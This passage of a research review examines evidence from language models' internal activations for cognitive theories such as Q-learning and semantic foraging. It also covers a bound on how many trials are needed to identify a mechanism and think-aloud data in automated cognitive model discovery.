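Llama represents each piece of text as 8,192 numbers at each of 80 layers, and each number may contribute to several concepts. Demircan and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer, a small network that represents that layer's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature that best matched the fitted errors was in layer 34 and had a correlation of 0.58 with them.

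A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variance, and some correlation is likely when researchers pick the best match from many features. So the researchers also switched the feature off while Llama played. Llama then earned less, and its choices became less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature least correlated with the error did not make its choices less like Q-learning. When the researchers set the original feature to a strongly negative value, later layers tracked both values and errors less well.

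In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a five-by-five grid. The researchers found four features with correlations of at least 0.75, and switching off these features made Llama's predictions much worse.

These interventions show that the features matter for Llama's performance, which no analysis of its choices alone could have shown. They don't fully establish that Llama runs Q-learning. The control features were those least related to the prediction error, so they may have had little to do with the task. A stricter test would switch off features that track reward or surprise but not the prediction error. The candidate models also included no planner, although a planner would learn to make the same first choice. As with any model comparison, researchers may look for the winning model's variables and not for those of a rival they left out.

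Other researchers have since looked for reward signals without first fitting a model to choices. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small group of "value neurons" that predict value, and another of "dopamine neurons" whose activity resembles a prediction error at each step of the language model's reasoning. Both names come from an analogy with the brain. Interventions on the value neurons suggest that their role is specific to reward.

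### Testing a theory of human memory inside language models

Cognitive models also make predictions about internal activity in tasks that don't involve rewards. When people are asked to name as many animals as they can, they usually list related ones together, such as farm animals, and then switch to another group. One theory compares this to foraging, in which an animal leaves a patch as its food runs out. Language models produce similar lists, but this doesn't show that they use a similar process.

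Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, tested the foraging theory on five open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For four of the models, they used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a middle layer's activity which words the model is inclined to produce. Among the 25 most active words, they counted the animals in the current group that the model had not yet named.

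As this internal supply shrank, the model became more likely to switch groups. In three of the four models, the supply predicted switching better than the total number of animals left in the group did. Words for the next group, such as "water" for a run of sea creatures, also became more active before the switch. In another experiment, the researchers made switches more or less frequent by changing the models' activity along directions associated with switching.

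The foraging theory had specified which internal quantity should predict a switch, and the researchers found it, so this is better evidence than the resemblance between lists. But the low supply could be a result of the decision to switch rather than its cause, because animals from the old group may become less active once the model is about to switch. The steering experiments don't rule this out, since they changed switching directly, not the supply. A more decisive test would be to keep the current group's unnamed animals active artificially and check whether the model stays with that group for longer.

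Internal evidence can also help distinguish a bad decision from a sensible decision based on a false belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes agents that move through a grid towards a goal. The researchers used probes to reconstruct each agent's map of the grid from its activations, then worked out the best moves on that map. The agents' moves were broadly consistent with their own maps, so a move that looks like a mistake on the true grid may be reasonable on the agent's map.

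Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's goals from its errors. A decoded map gives an observer some of the missing information, but the map depends on the probe, which might recover information that the agent doesn't use.

Researchers have also used language models' internal features to improve models of people. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped these features into 270 clusters with interpretable functions. They used the clusters to identify strategies in language models' simulations of human decisions, then revised classical decision models accordingly. The revised models fitted held-out behaviour better. The features were only a source of ideas for the changes, so the better fit supports the revised equations but doesn't show that people and language models share a mechanism.

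### How much internal evidence is enough?

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out when an experiment can settle a claim about how a network computes. Their measure, D*, is the amount of information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. If α is the accepted chance of wrongly asserting the claim, then

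average number of trials needed ≥ log(1/α) / D*

For a 5% error rate, log(1/α) is about 3, so a D* of 0.1 requires at least 30 trials and a D* of 0.001 requires at least 3,000. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

D* depends on what the experimenter can observe and change. He and colleagues built a network with feedback loops and a simple chain without any, and proved that both give the same outputs for the same inputs at a chosen delay, so D* is zero for experiments that set the input and read the output at that delay. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right answer takes about 17 trials if the experimenter records a single unit inside the network, and about four trials if they record all four units.

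Trained networks that perform equally well also often differ internally. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 were always right. To find which units carried the answer, they replaced the activity of some units with activity from a different input and checked whether the output changed to match that input. The smallest group of units that reliably had this effect contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

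Access to only part of a network may not be enough to identify its mechanism. When the researchers left one unit of a small network unrecorded, very different mechanisms could produce exactly the same recordings, no matter how many the researchers made. In a network with two hidden units, changing the state of one of them once was enough to distinguish mechanisms that could not be distinguished by observation. This matters for large language models because researchers usually examine only some of their layers or features.

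He and colleagues also tested 223 claims about real language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and their method certified 220 of them. Most of these claims were about which components carry particular information. The claim that an agent uses Q-learning is much broader, because it specifies what the components compute and how they change with experience. Researchers would have to break it into smaller claims of this kind and test each one.

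### Asking people to think aloud

Researchers can't intervene on people's thoughts in this way, but they can ask people to say what they are thinking. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tested whether this changes the cognitive model that researchers arrive at. 72 people talked through 19 choices between risky options. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then wrote candidate models of each person as short programs and revised them according to how well they predicted held-out choices. It received only the person's choices in one condition, and also what the person had said in the other.

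The researchers sorted the best programs into three main families. Integrated-utility models transform and combine each option's features before comparing the options. Explicit comparators calculate a utility for each option and subtract one from the other. Rule-based models apply conditions, such as avoiding any option with a large possible loss. For 69.4% of people, adding their spoken reasoning changed the family of the best program. The most common change from an explicit comparator was to an integrated-utility model.

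The programs written with spoken reasoning also predicted held-out choices better on average, but they had a lower BIC for only 43 of the 72 people (59.7%). A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight if the spoken reasoning made no difference. The average improvement must come partly from larger gains among the people whom the spoken reasoning helped.

The 69.4% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. The search for programs is partly random, so two searches using only the same person's choices might also end in different families. Xie and colleagues ran each search ten times but reported only the best program from each condition, not how often the family changed between repeats. If it changed between repeats half the time, spoken reasoning would explain much less of the difference.

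The families may also overlap in their predictions. A softmax depends only on differences, so a program that calculates two utilities and applies a softmax can make the same predictions as one that subtracts the utilities first. Some changes between families were more substantial, such as transforming gains, losses or probabilities before combining them. But when two programs predict the same choices, held-out data can't show which is right, and the only evidence for one over the other is what the person said.

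Like a language model's written trace, a person's spoken reasoning may leave out steps or include reasons that didn't affect the choice. Chen and colleagues could delete parts of a trace and let the language model choose again, but researchers can't remove a thought from a person and repeat the decision. They could still test a program suggested by spoken reasoning on new choices where the rival program predicts something different.
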